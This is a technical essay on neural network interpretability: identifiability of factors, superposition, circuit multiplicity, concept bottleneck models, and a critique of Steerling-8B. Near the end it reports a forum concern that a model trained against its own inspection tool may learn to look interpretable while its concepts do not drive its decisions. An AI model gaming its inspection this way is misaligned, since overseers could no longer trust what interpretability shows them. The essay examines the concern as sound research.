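The best opaque model had a lower error than the EBM on nine of the ten datasets. The gap ranged from under 1 percent to almost a factor of five. It was around 10 percent in several cases and very large on the auction data. This comparison somewhat favours the opaque models, because it picks the best of three after seeing the results. Individually, random forests and XGBoost each had a higher error than the EBM on four datasets, and LightGBM did on three. Liu and Hiabu used a single split of each dataset, gave no confidence intervals, and chose the datasets to show where TSL does well and badly. The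 results are therefore rough, but they don't support a general claim that additive models are as accurate as opaque ones.

On the social mobility data, however, the EBM may have performed worse because of its scale, and an EBM with a logarithmic link might have done much better. Earlier research had found that this data is additive on a logarithmic scale. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, a single product of positive functions is an additive model with the logarithm as its link function *g*. Lengerich and colleagues use the same fact to show that an interaction can vanish when the scale changes.

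TSL goes beyond additive models only when it uses several products. Within one product, changing an input multiplies the result by a fixed ratio whatever the other inputs are, so each factor can be read on its own. With several products, the other inputs determine how much each product contributes, so the ratio is no longer fixed and the factors can't be read separately.

The factors may not be unique either. If the data covers only some regions of the input space, we can double one factor and halve another within a single region without changing any prediction on the data. Liu and Hiabu found that repeated fits of the same stage converged on two different sets of factors. They call this non-uniqueness the method's principal limitation and warn against treating the factors as uniquely recoverable. They still consider EBMs the stronger readable choice for largely additive problems.

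## Theory: whether a network's dimensions are uniquely determined

Tensor Separation Learning can fit the same data with different sets of factors, and the data don't determine which set is right. Neural networks have this problem too. A report that the twelfth unit of a layer tracks "legal text" may describe a fact about the network, or it may depend on the reader's choice of coordinates. Several theorems address this question, and their conclusions depend on their assumptions about the network and the data.

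### Rotating a layer

Suppose a network computes a hidden layer *h* = *Wx* from its input *x*, and then an output *y* = *Vh*. Let *R* be a rotation, which its transpose *R*<sup>T</sup> undoes. If we replace *W* by *RW* and *V* by *VR*<sup>T</sup>, the output is *VR*<sup>T</sup>*RWx* = *VWx*, which is unchanged for every input. This is the earlier argument with the invertible transformation *M* restricted to a rotation. Rotations also preserve distances and angles, so we can't detect the change by measuring how far apart two inputs lie in the layer.

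Suppose a lending model has two hidden units, one for income and one for savings. For one applicant, the units have values *h* = (3, 1), and the output weights are *V* = (2, 1). A 45° rotation turns any pair (*a*, *b*) into ((*a* − *b*)/√2, (*a* + *b*)/√2).

| | First unit (value × weight) | Second unit (value × weight) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 7 |
| Rotated | 1.41 × 0.71 = 1 | 2.83 × 2.12 = 6 | 7 |

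In the rotated network, the first unit measures income minus savings and the second measures income plus savings. Setting the first unit to zero lowers the score by 6 in the original network and by 1 in the rotated one. The table predicts both drops exactly. An exact sum and a successful ablation can't show that someone has found the natural parts of a layer like this, because every rotation passes both tests.

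Some statements about a layer still hold after it is rotated. Elhage and colleagues note that we can study a layer without special coordinates if we pick out directions in another way, for instance by subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "woman". This direction rotates with the layer, so it refers to the same thing in every rotated version of the network, while "the first coordinate" does not.

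### What a nonlinearity settles

Most layers apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. With ReLU, the lending model computes *y* = *V* ReLU(*Wx*). For an applicant with *Wx* = (1, 3), the original network gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. In the rotated network the two values are −1.41 and 2.83. ReLU sets the first to zero, so the output is 2.12 × 2.83 = 6. Rotating the dimensions can now change the function the network computes.

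With ReLU, the only invertible linear changes that the next layer's weights can still undo are reordering the units and multiplying a unit by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, neither of which mixes units. This is why asking what a unit means makes more sense in some layers than in others. According to Elhage and colleagues, it makes sense for the units inside a language model's feed-forward blocks, which apply a function like ReLU, but not for word embeddings or the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its results.

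This argument fixes the coordinates of a given network, but another network can do the same task with different internal parts. Here are two ReLU networks for exclusive-or:

- Network A has units ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>) and ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 1). It subtracts twice the second from the first.
- Network B has units ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) and ReLU(*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>). It adds them.

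Both networks are correct on all four input combinations in the data. A's first unit counts how many inputs are on, and its second detects when both are on. B's units each detect one of the two ways the inputs can differ. No reordering or rescaling turns one network into the other, and they can disagree outside the data. If both inputs are 0.5, for example, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0. Statisticians call the existence of many equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film about witnesses who give conflicting accounts of one event.

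### Why data alone can't reveal the factors

Perhaps training picks out natural dimensions because the data have natural factors. Pictures of a shape, for example, might vary in the shape's size and brightness. A representation is disentangled if changing one such factor changes only one dimension of the representation. Many researchers hoped to learn disentangled representations without supervision, that is, from pictures without labels for the factors.

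Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions about both the model and the data. Their theorem says that for any two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many other sets of factors that have exactly the same distribution, and in which each new factor depends on all the old ones. The proof constructs them:

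1. Convert each factor to its percentile. The factors are now independent and uniformly distributed.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal distribution (the bell curve). Independent normal values form a round cloud of points.
3. Rotate the cloud, using a rotation (or reflection) that mixes every coordinate with every other. A round cloud looks the same after rotation, so the new coordinates are also independent and normal.
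4. Undo the second step and then the first.

A picture at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness has normal values of 1 and 0. The 45° rotation turns these into 0.71 and 0.71, which put the picture at the 76th percentile on both new factors. If we reduce only the size to the 50th percentile, both new factors fall to the 50th. The new factors describe each picture as completely as size and brightness do, but each one mixes the two.

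A learning method has only the pictures to learn from, and their distribution is the same whether they are described by size and brightness or by the new factors. A representation that separates the factors in one description mixes those in the other, and more pictures don't help the method choose between the descriptions. People prefer size and brightness for reasons that can't be learned from the distribution of pictures.

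The theorem covers independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also covers arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads some methods to the right factors anyway. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors. All were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few noisy numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. They compared six methods, each with six settings of its main parameter and 50 random seeds, and measured disentanglement in six ways. On average, the choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in the scores, and method and setting together explained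 59 percent. The rest was due to the seed, which often led a run with a bad setting to score higher than a run with a good one.

They also found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. For instance, how well a model rebuilt its pictures was not a dependable guide to how well it separated the factors. They then used labels to choose a setting on one dataset and applied that setting to another. The resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one 59 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent when the dataset stayed the same.

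The experiments used simple images and methods available in 2018, and a wider range of settings might have favoured some methods. But the results show that, in practice, the built-in biases of six leading methods were too weak to make up for the missing information.

### Extra observations that restore uniqueness

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the branch of statistics concerned with recovering independent sources from mixtures, such as separate voices from the recordings of several microphones. If the mixing is linear and the sources are not normally distributed, the sources are identifiable. For example, if two independent sources give points spread evenly over a square, a 45° rotation turns the square into a diamond. One coordinate can then be extreme only if the other is near zero, so the rotated coordinates are not independent. This guarantee no longer holds when the mixing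 is nonlinear, because the mixing can first reshape the square into a round cloud, as in the proof above.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, showed how to restore uniqueness by observing something more. Their auxiliary variable *u* might be the time of each observation or the history of the series. The sources *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>, … must be independent once we know *u*:

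log *p*(*s* | *u*) = *q*<sub>1</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *u*) + *q*<sub>2</sub>(*s*<sub>2</sub>, *u*) + …

To find them, we train a classifier to tell real pairs (*x*, *u*) from pairs with *u* shuffled. The classifier can succeed only by learning how the distribution of *x* changes with *u*.

A second condition is that *u* affects the sources in sufficiently different ways, which the theorem expresses as the linear independence of certain vectors. For example, two normally distributed sources might both have a variance of 1 in the morning. Their data points then form a round cloud, so we can't detect a rotation. In the evening, the first source's variance rises to 4 and the cloud is stretched. Coordinates rotated by 45° now have a correlation of 0.6, so they can't be the independent sources. If both variances had risen to 4, the cloud would still be round and the evening data wouldn't help us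 detect a rotation.

An intervention can also serve as *u*. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) gives an experimental condition as an example. An experimenter could change the lighting in some pictures and use the record of which ones were changed as *u*. The factors must still be independent within each experimental condition, and the conditions must affect them differently.

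When the conditions hold, the method recovers the sources up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. For example, a dimension may be the cube of temperature, but not a mixture of temperature and humidity. According to Barbiero and colleagues, stretching a scale this way is harmless because a concept's meaning to a person depends on which changes raise its score, and the size of the rise is a convention, like the choice of units. A reversed scale would need a new label, since the changes that used to raise the score would now lower it.

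*Finite-Sample Analysis* notes that the original proofs of this guarantee hold only as the amount of data goes to infinity and don't establish how much is enough. The proofs also cover only methods that train with *u* in the prescribed way. A language model that learns to predict the next token doesn't, so the theorem doesn't apply to its units. Even when the sources are uniquely determined, people may not have a word for each one.

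### Three features in two dimensions

So far each factor could have a dimension of its own, which is impossible under superposition. A simple symmetrical case has three features in two dimensions, as three arrows at 120° to each other:

*w*<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0), *w*<sub>2</sub> = (−0.5, 0.87), *w*<sub>3</sub> = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer stores the sum of the active features' arrows. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of this sum with that feature's arrow and applies ReLU. The dot product of two different arrows is −0.5.

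| Active features | Stored vector | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout is perfect when one feature is active, has half the proper strength when two are active, and fails completely when three are active. It works only if features are rarely active together. If each feature is independently active half the time, 57 percent of the inputs with any active feature have more than one, compared with 5 percent if each is active 5 percent of the time.

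ReLU is essential because it removes the −0.5s. Elhage and colleagues show that whether a network learns to represent another feature depends on how the benefit compares with the harm from interference. In a linear network the harm is always greater, so the network never stores more features than it has dimensions. With ReLU, negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active. They also note that a space of many dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so the interference between any two can be much smaller than in the triangle.

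Reading this layer one coordinate at a time is misleading. The first coordinate rises when the first feature appears, but also when the second or third disappears. We can also rotate the whole triangle without changing the output, since ReLU acts only after the readout. Rotation changes the coordinates but not the angles between the arrows, so the arrows are better candidates for the layer's real parts.

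Recovering the feature values from the stored vector requires a further assumption. Because the three arrows add up to zero, feature values of (1, 1, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) produce the same stored vector. We can choose the first only if we assume that as few features as possible are active. Sparse autoencoders use a similar assumption to find directions in real networks, and training them with different seeds doesn't always produce the same directions.

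It is also unclear what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues feel that "cat" and "car" are features while "cat plus car" is a mixture, but they admit to having no satisfactory definition. They provisionally treat a feature as a property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated unit. That would make features facts about networks in general rather than the reader's choices, but nobody can check it directly for a given network. The amount of superposition also depends on training. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, changes the amount in toy models. As of 2026, researchers still dispute whether real neurons show superposition at all.

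### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a fixed network with fixed coordinates may have more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the usual tests. They trained a network to compute exclusive-or. It had two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough for a program to try almost every possible explanation.

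The first search began with circuits, meaning parts of the network that can compute exclusive-or on their own. The program removed different combinations of units and connections and ran what remained. It found 85 circuits that computed exclusive-or without error. It then looked for ways to interpret every unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched the unit's activations. It found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

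The second search began with two candidate algorithms and looked for units that could hold their intermediate results. It tested each placement of results in units with interchange interventions. The program ran the network on one input, overwrote a unit with the value it had on a second input, and checked whether the output matched the algorithm's output after the same swap. It found 159 placements that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

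When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

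Part of this total comes from differences that hardly matter. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and in some of them a unit is "NOT A" while in others it is "A NOR B". These differ only when A is 0 and B is 1, which can't happen because in those interpretations A is a NAND gate and B a NOR gate on the same inputs. Two of the algorithms that passed for the same network are also the same formula, written with "A and B" in one and "not (A and B)" in the other.

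Other differences between interpretations are real. Suppose a unit's value is 0, 0.5 or 1 when none, one or both of the inputs are on. The unit is an AND gate if we count only values above 0.75 as "on", and an OR gate if we count all values above 0.25. The program allows any cutoff that separates the values, so it allows both interpretations. In the network with 24 interpretations, either of two units could also hold the result of the same OR. The counts therefore overstate the disagreement, but some ambiguity would remain even if we removed every trivial variant.

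### Whether several explanations are a problem

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that explanations needn't be unique. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control a network, even if other explanations do too. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics are a well-known precedent in physics, since they start from different quantities and give identical predictions. For those who do want uniqueness, Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough. In their experiments, more than one explanation remained after applying this preference, and it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more unit.

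Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they hold that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a network is well defined. Even if this is true, several explanations can fit the same network well.

The reply based on usefulness is convincing when the explanations imply the same results for every change a person might make to the network, but weaker when they don't. For example, removing one circuit won't stop a behaviour if a second circuit can also produce it.

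There is some evidence of such redundancy in language models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied questions that take two steps, for instance from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and from Simba to the villain Scar. For each question he selected 12 units and overwrote them with their values from the first step alone, which usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Overwriting 12 random units never did. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. The table covers the questions on which overwriting the full group changed the model's preference.

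| Model | Questions on which two subsets with no unit in common each changed the preference |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7 of 8 |

Yavuz judged these subsets by the model's scores and didn't check what text the model would write. Overwriting the 12 units with values from an unrelated question also weakened the correct answer, so part of the effect is just disruption. The results show that the full group is often unnecessary, but they don't show that each subset represents Simba.

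*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If an output is roughly a sum of contributions from many connections, many subsets of those connections have almost the same sum. For example, twenty contributions have over a million subsets. If all the sums lie between 0 and 10, each interval of width 0.01 contains about a thousand of them on average. When the model's top answer scores clearly above the alternatives, such small differences don't change the prediction. The proof assumes that the network is approximately linear around the inputs being studied.

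Circuit discovery can produce different circuits for the same task, depending on its settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which one person gives something to another. Mahale ran circuit discovery with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind that the EU's AI Act might require from a company. Two circuits typically shared 4 percent of their combined connections, and 73 percent of pairs led to different statements. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. The circuits' functional agreement was barely above chance, which counts against the defence that different circuits often perform the same computation and that it therefore matters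 little which one a researcher reports.

The 4 percent figure may overstate how much the circuits differ, because the settings produced circuits of very different sizes. A circuit of 10 connections that lies inside one of 1,000 shares only 1 percent of their combined connections. But when Mahale compared circuits of equal size and asked only whether they lay in the early, middle or late layers, 27 percent of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38 percent for random circuits. He studied one task in one model, and he varied the analyst's settings, not the network.

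## Performance comparisons: models trained to be readable

The circuits in these last experiments all came from networks that had already been trained, with no requirement that their parts be readable. Another approach is to choose readable parts first and then train a network that uses them. Researchers can then measure how much this constraint reduces performance by training an otherwise identical network without it and comparing the two.

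### Concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues named the best-known design of this kind in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their model computes *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* turns the input into a short list of named concepts and *f* makes the prediction from that list alone. In a medical example, *g* estimates whether an X-ray shows signs such as bone spurs, and *f* turns these estimates into a score for arthritis severity. A doctor who notices that *g* missed a bone spur can correct the entry and run *f* again.

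According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), the term covers an older family of methods dating back to at least 2009. Early versions needed people to label every training example with its concepts. Models that match images with text, especially CLIP, have since removed this requirement for images.

Koh and colleagues trained *f* on the true concepts, on the concepts predicted by an already trained *g*, or jointly with *g*, using a parameter to set how much concept errors counted. All three versions made about as many errors on the final task as ordinary networks did. However, the bottleneck models had learned from concept labels that the ordinary networks never saw. When ordinary networks also learned the concepts as a side task, they improved. So the bottleneck may have made the models less accurate, and the extra labels may have hidden this. But nobody can correct the networks with the side task through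 their concepts, because their final predictions don't depend on them.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) questioned whether learned concepts match their names. It used post-hoc methods to trace the concepts back to the input and found that they didn't correspond to anything meaningful there. A variable called "wing color" might get its value from something other than the wing. The paper raised particular doubts about training both functions together, the method Koh and colleagues preferred. Its evidence depends on the reliability of the post-hoc methods, but it shows that a low error on the final task doesn't guarantee that the concept labels are accurate.

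A strict bottleneck also needs a list of concepts that covers everything the task requires. Experts can write such a list for arthritis but not for all of language. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues added a second channel of unlabelled concepts for whatever the list leaves out. Ismail later helped design Steerling-8B, which has both this channel and a residual.

### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

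Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, trained to fill in blanks that replace some of the tokens in a text. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill the positions within a block in any order. The concept layer sits between the main network and the output layer.

1. The main network computes a representation *h* of 4,096 numbers for each position.
2. A small network reads *h* and gives each of 33,732 labelled concepts an activation between 0 and 1. Another small network does the same for 101,196 unlabelled concepts.
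3. Every concept has its own learned vector. The layer takes the 32 most active labelled concepts, multiplies each vector by its activation and adds up the results to get *k̂*. It does the same with the 128 most active unlabelled concepts to get *û*.
4. The layer computes the residual, *ε* = *h* − *k̂* − *û*.
5. It adds the three vectors together and passes the sum to the output layer.

Because the output layer is linear, the logit of a token *y* splits in the same way:

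logit(*y*) = *k̂*·*W*<sub>y</sub> + *û*·*W*<sub>y</sub> + *ε*·*W*<sub>y</sub>

The first term splits further into one contribution per labelled concept.

The labels come from Atlas, a system that Madsen and colleagues built because they could find no suitable list of concepts. A language model wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages. A clustering program grouped the tags, and the language model named the groups. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus. On passages it hadn't seen, an automated judge gave this smaller model's labels an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present. Steerling-8B therefore learned its concepts from fairly noisy examples. (Guide Labs also asked people to rate a sample of the names, a study that belongs with the other evidence from human readers.)

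Everything before the concept layer is an ordinary transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and remains as opaque as any other.

### Why the sum is always exact

Substituting the definition of *ε* into the last step gives

*k̂* + *û* + *ε* = *k̂* + *û* + (*h* − *k̂* − *û*) = *h*

So in normal use, the output layer receives exactly the *h* that the main network produced. Removing the concept layer from the trained model would not change any prediction. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* says the layer "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", but this isn't true of a model with a residual.

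The equation holds for any *k̂* and *û* whatsoever. Suppose that *h* = (4, 2) and *W*<sub>y</sub> = (1, 0.5), so that the logit is 5. Here are three ways to split it:

| Split | Labelled *k̂* | Unlabelled *û* | Residual *ε* | Contributions to the logit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible concepts | (3, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 3.5 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 5 | 85% |
| Arbitrary *k̂* | (−7, 10) | (1, 1) | (10, −9) | −2 + 1.5 + 5.5 = 5 | 39% |
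| Arbitrary *k̂*, with *û* filling the gap | (−7, 10) | (11, −8) | (0, 0) | −2 + 7 + 0 = 5 | 100% |

All three splits are exact. The last column uses Guide Labs' measure of coverage, which adds up the absolute contributions of *k̂* and *û* and divides by the total including *ε*. The second split scores poorly on this measure, but the third gets a perfect score because labelled and unlabelled concepts count equally. If only labelled concepts counted, coverage would be 70 percent in the first split and 22 percent in the third.

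Deleting a concept doesn't help either. If we subtract the meaningless vector (−7, 10) and leave *û* and *ε* as they were, the logit rises by 2, exactly as the table predicts. (We do have to leave *ε* as it was. If the program recomputed it after the deletion, the residual would put back whatever we had removed.)

Each concept in the concept layer has its own vector, which Madsen and colleagues write avoids superposition by construction. But nearly 135,000 vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions have to overlap, like the three arrows in two dimensions earlier. Many different combinations of concepts add up to the same *h*, and the two small networks determine which one the reader sees. The combination they select may be a good one, but showing this requires evidence from coverage and the accuracy of the labels.

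### What training rewards

The concept layer affects training. Training randomly sets parts of the residual *ε* to zero, so a model that relied heavily on it would often predict badly. Madsen and colleagues also combine four losses, quantities that training is designed to reduce.

The language modelling loss measures how well the model fills in the blanks, and the concept loss measures how well it detects the labelled concepts. Because the labels apply to whole passages, the concept loss uses the probability that a concept appears at least once, 1 − (1 − *k*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *k*<sub>2</sub>)…, where each *k* is the concept's activation at one blank. For example, activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give a probability of 0.64.

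The reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled concepts. It subtracts the vectors of the correct labelled concepts from *h* and penalises the difference between *û* and the remainder. As *û* gets closer to the remainder, *ε* shrinks, even if the labelled concepts explain little. Training therefore pushes the model towards splits with a small residual, and the third row of the table has the smallest residual possible.

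The independence loss is meant to stop *û* from repeating what *k̂* contains. It penalizes covariance between the two, which detects only linear relationships. For example, a number equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 has no covariance with its square, even though it determines the square. The unlabelled concepts could repeat information about the labelled ones in this way without penalty.

Early in training, the model predicts concepts poorly, so Madsen and colleagues use teacher forcing, which means replacing its predictions for labelled concepts with the correct answers. The replacement rate starts at 100%, falls to 50% during the main training run on 1.2 trillion tokens, and reaches zero by the end of a second stage on another 150 billion. Teacher forcing also limits concept leakage, since the model can't encode extra information in activations that have been replaced with the correct values.

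Leaving out the residual would make coverage 100 percent by definition. Madsen and colleagues tried this on a model with about a billion parameters, but it lost so much performance that they kept the residual. This is the most direct evidence on whether a language model can keep what it learned while using only its concepts. A model of this design could not, even with three unlabelled concepts for every labelled one. The software page where Guide Labs distributes the model describes *ε* as a "small correction term", which understates its importance.

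### Four measures of interpretability

Madsen and colleagues measured four properties of Steerling-8B after each stage of training. The final stage taught it to follow instructions.

| Metric | Main training | Second stage | Instruction stage | Did training optimize it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | Yes, directly |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 | Yes, directly |
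| Concept contribution, or coverage (0 to 1) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 | Yes, through the reconstruction loss and the dropped residual |
| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 | Not in main training, but closely related to a loss in the second stage |

A concept loss of 0.002 is an average over 33,732 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given passage, so it can be this low even if the model detects concepts poorly. The Atlas labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each held-out passage. If that is typical, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002. To show that Steerling-8B detects concepts well, Guide Labs would need to compare it with a baseline like this one or report how often it finds the right concepts.

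The independence loss has no natural scale, so we can only compare its values with each other. The overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts was greatest in the instruction-following model, which is the version most people would use.

A coverage of 0.876 means that labelled and unlabelled concepts together made up about seven eighths of the total contribution, by absolute size. Coverage doesn't separate the two kinds, so a model could score 0.876 whether it relied mostly on labelled concepts or hardly used them.

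Known concept alignment is the most informative of the four metrics because it tests the labels. For each concept in a sample, Madsen and colleagues listed the tokens whose logits the concept's vector raises most, and a language model rated how well they matched the label. A score of 3 means a partial match with significant off-topic tokens, and 4 means a good match with minor noise. No loss in the main training run tied concepts to particular tokens, so the score of 3.73 after that run is evidence that many labels fit. The second stage added a loss that rewarded the model for producing a concept's characteristic words when someone added the concept's vector. This is close to what the metric measures, but the score rose by only 0.04. The language model that rated the matches, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, had also written the labels.

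### The scaling study

To find out what the concept layer costs, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models. Two were ordinary autoregressive models, which write one token at a time from left to right, with and without a concept layer. The other two were diffusion models like Steerling-8B, again with and without the layer. For each of four computing budgets, they trained four to six sizes of model and estimated the size with the lowest loss. They then fitted curves to the results:

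| Family | Loss exponent | Size exponent | Estimated lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 0.528 | 1.857 |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 0.621 | 1.193 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 0.632 | 2.658 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 0.686 or 0.503 | 1.942 |

Ten times more compute lowers the loss by 13 percent with a loss exponent of −0.060 and by 15 percent with −0.070. The size exponent describes how quickly the best model size grows with the compute budget. For diffusion models with concepts, Madsen and colleagues give this exponent as 0.686 in the text of an appendix but 0.503 in the table beside it.

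They conclude that interpretability imposes a small, fixed offset, which Guide Labs' blog post calls a "fixed tax". But the exponents differ, so the gap between the two curves changes as the budget grows. Taken literally, these exponents would mean that models with a concept layer eventually overtake models without one. Madsen and colleagues offer a more believable explanation for the steeper curve. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the concept layer makes up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest models and 4 percent in Steerling-8B. This puts the small models at a disadvantage, and the curve is steep because the disadvantage shrinks as models grow.

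A shrinking performance penalty is good news for the design, but the fits are too uncertain to show how much of it remains in a large model. In the last column of the table, the concept layer appears to lower the best possible loss by about 0.7 for both kinds of model, but the 90 percent interval for diffusion models with concepts runs from about 0.14 to 2.47.

The budgets also covered a narrower range than the "three orders of magnitude" Madsen and colleagues describe. The budgets they list run from 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> arithmetic operations for the plain models and from 10<sup>19</sup> to about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> for the models with concepts. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10<sup>22</sup>, about 250 times the largest of these.

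The curves extrapolated fairly well over that distance. They predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72, which means the model gave the correct token roughly 10 percent less probability than expected. A simpler curve predicted 2.25. The closer prediction shows that models with a concept layer improve predictably, which matters to anyone planning to train a bigger one. We would need an otherwise identical model without the layer, trained on the same data with the same amount of compute, to learn how much the layer hurt Steerling-8B's performance.

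Madsen and colleagues also found that all four interpretability metrics improved with more compute. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models detect and separate concepts better, while more data brings concepts closer to their human labels. The company presents this as contrary to the usual expectation that larger models are harder to interpret. The improvement in the concept and independence losses is less surprising, because larger models generally get better at whatever their training rewards. The improvement in alignment is more interesting, since the main training run didn't reward it. However, alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of Steerling-8B's training and then declined to 3.73, even as the model saw more data. Several training settings changed over the same period, so we can't tell which was responsible.

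### Steerling-8B against its peers

The table gives language models' average scores on seven standard tests before instruction training. Madsen and colleagues took the other models' scores from published reports.

| Model | All seven tests | Five tests without mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 |
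| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is 6 points, or about 11 percent, behind. Madsen and colleagues consider this competitive because the others used between 2 and 16 times more computation. Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek overall, but only because of its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. It scored 44.4, while LLaMA2 and DeepSeek scored 13.1 and 17.4. Its score had been 14.0 before a second stage of training with extra mathematics and code. On the other five tests, it scored lower than every other model in the table.

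The gap widened after instruction training. Steerling-8B then averaged 33.6 on six tests, compared with 45.4 for the five peers that Madsen and colleagues list. All five are also old by 2026 standards.

It would be unfair to blame the whole gap on the concept layer, because Steerling-8B was trained with less compute and its main training data contained little mathematics or code. Madsen and colleagues also found that they had blanked out too much of the text late in the main run. The model lost about a quarter of its best score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before the second stage reversed the loss. For the same reasons, the comparison can't show that the concept layer did not hurt performance. LLaDA, the closest match because it is also a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, scored 10 points higher but had more training.

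### Critics and outside descriptions

In its February 2026 release announcement, Guide Labs called Steerling-8B the first interpretable model that can trace any token to its input, to concepts and to its training data. Only the trace to concepts is an exact sum. For the trace to training data, a different model turns every training passage into a vector, and a small network translates Steerling-8B's representation into the same format. A search then finds the most similar passages. Madsen and colleagues state that this measures similarity, not whether a passage caused the output.

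A post on the LessWrong forum, also called *Steerling-8B*, compares the model to an ordinary diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder placed before the output layer. The post raises a concern about the loss that matches activations to labels. Forum members call training a model to do well on the tool used to inspect it "The Most Forbidden Technique", because the model may learn to look interpretable while its concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

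Part of this objection fails, because deleting a concept does change the logits. But deleting the arbitrary vector in the earlier example changed them too. The rest of the objection stands. The model was trained to do well on three of the four metrics, so good scores on them can't show that the main network reasons with the concepts on the list. Good results on tests that training didn't reward would be much stronger evidence.

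*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), an analysis from outside Guide Labs, reduces Steerling-8B's essential calculations to about 30 lines of code and describes the model as the largest publicly available one that is interpretable by design. This helps others reproduce the architecture, but it doesn't test the concept labels. Guide Labs' software package lets people run the model but doesn't include the training code, so outsiders can probe the concepts more easily than they can train the missing comparison model.

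### Networks with most connections removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI tried to make the whole path through a network readable by training language models with most of the weights forced to zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each unit connects to only a few others. The researchers did not supply a list of concepts. They hoped that a person could follow the few remaining connections and work out what each unit does.

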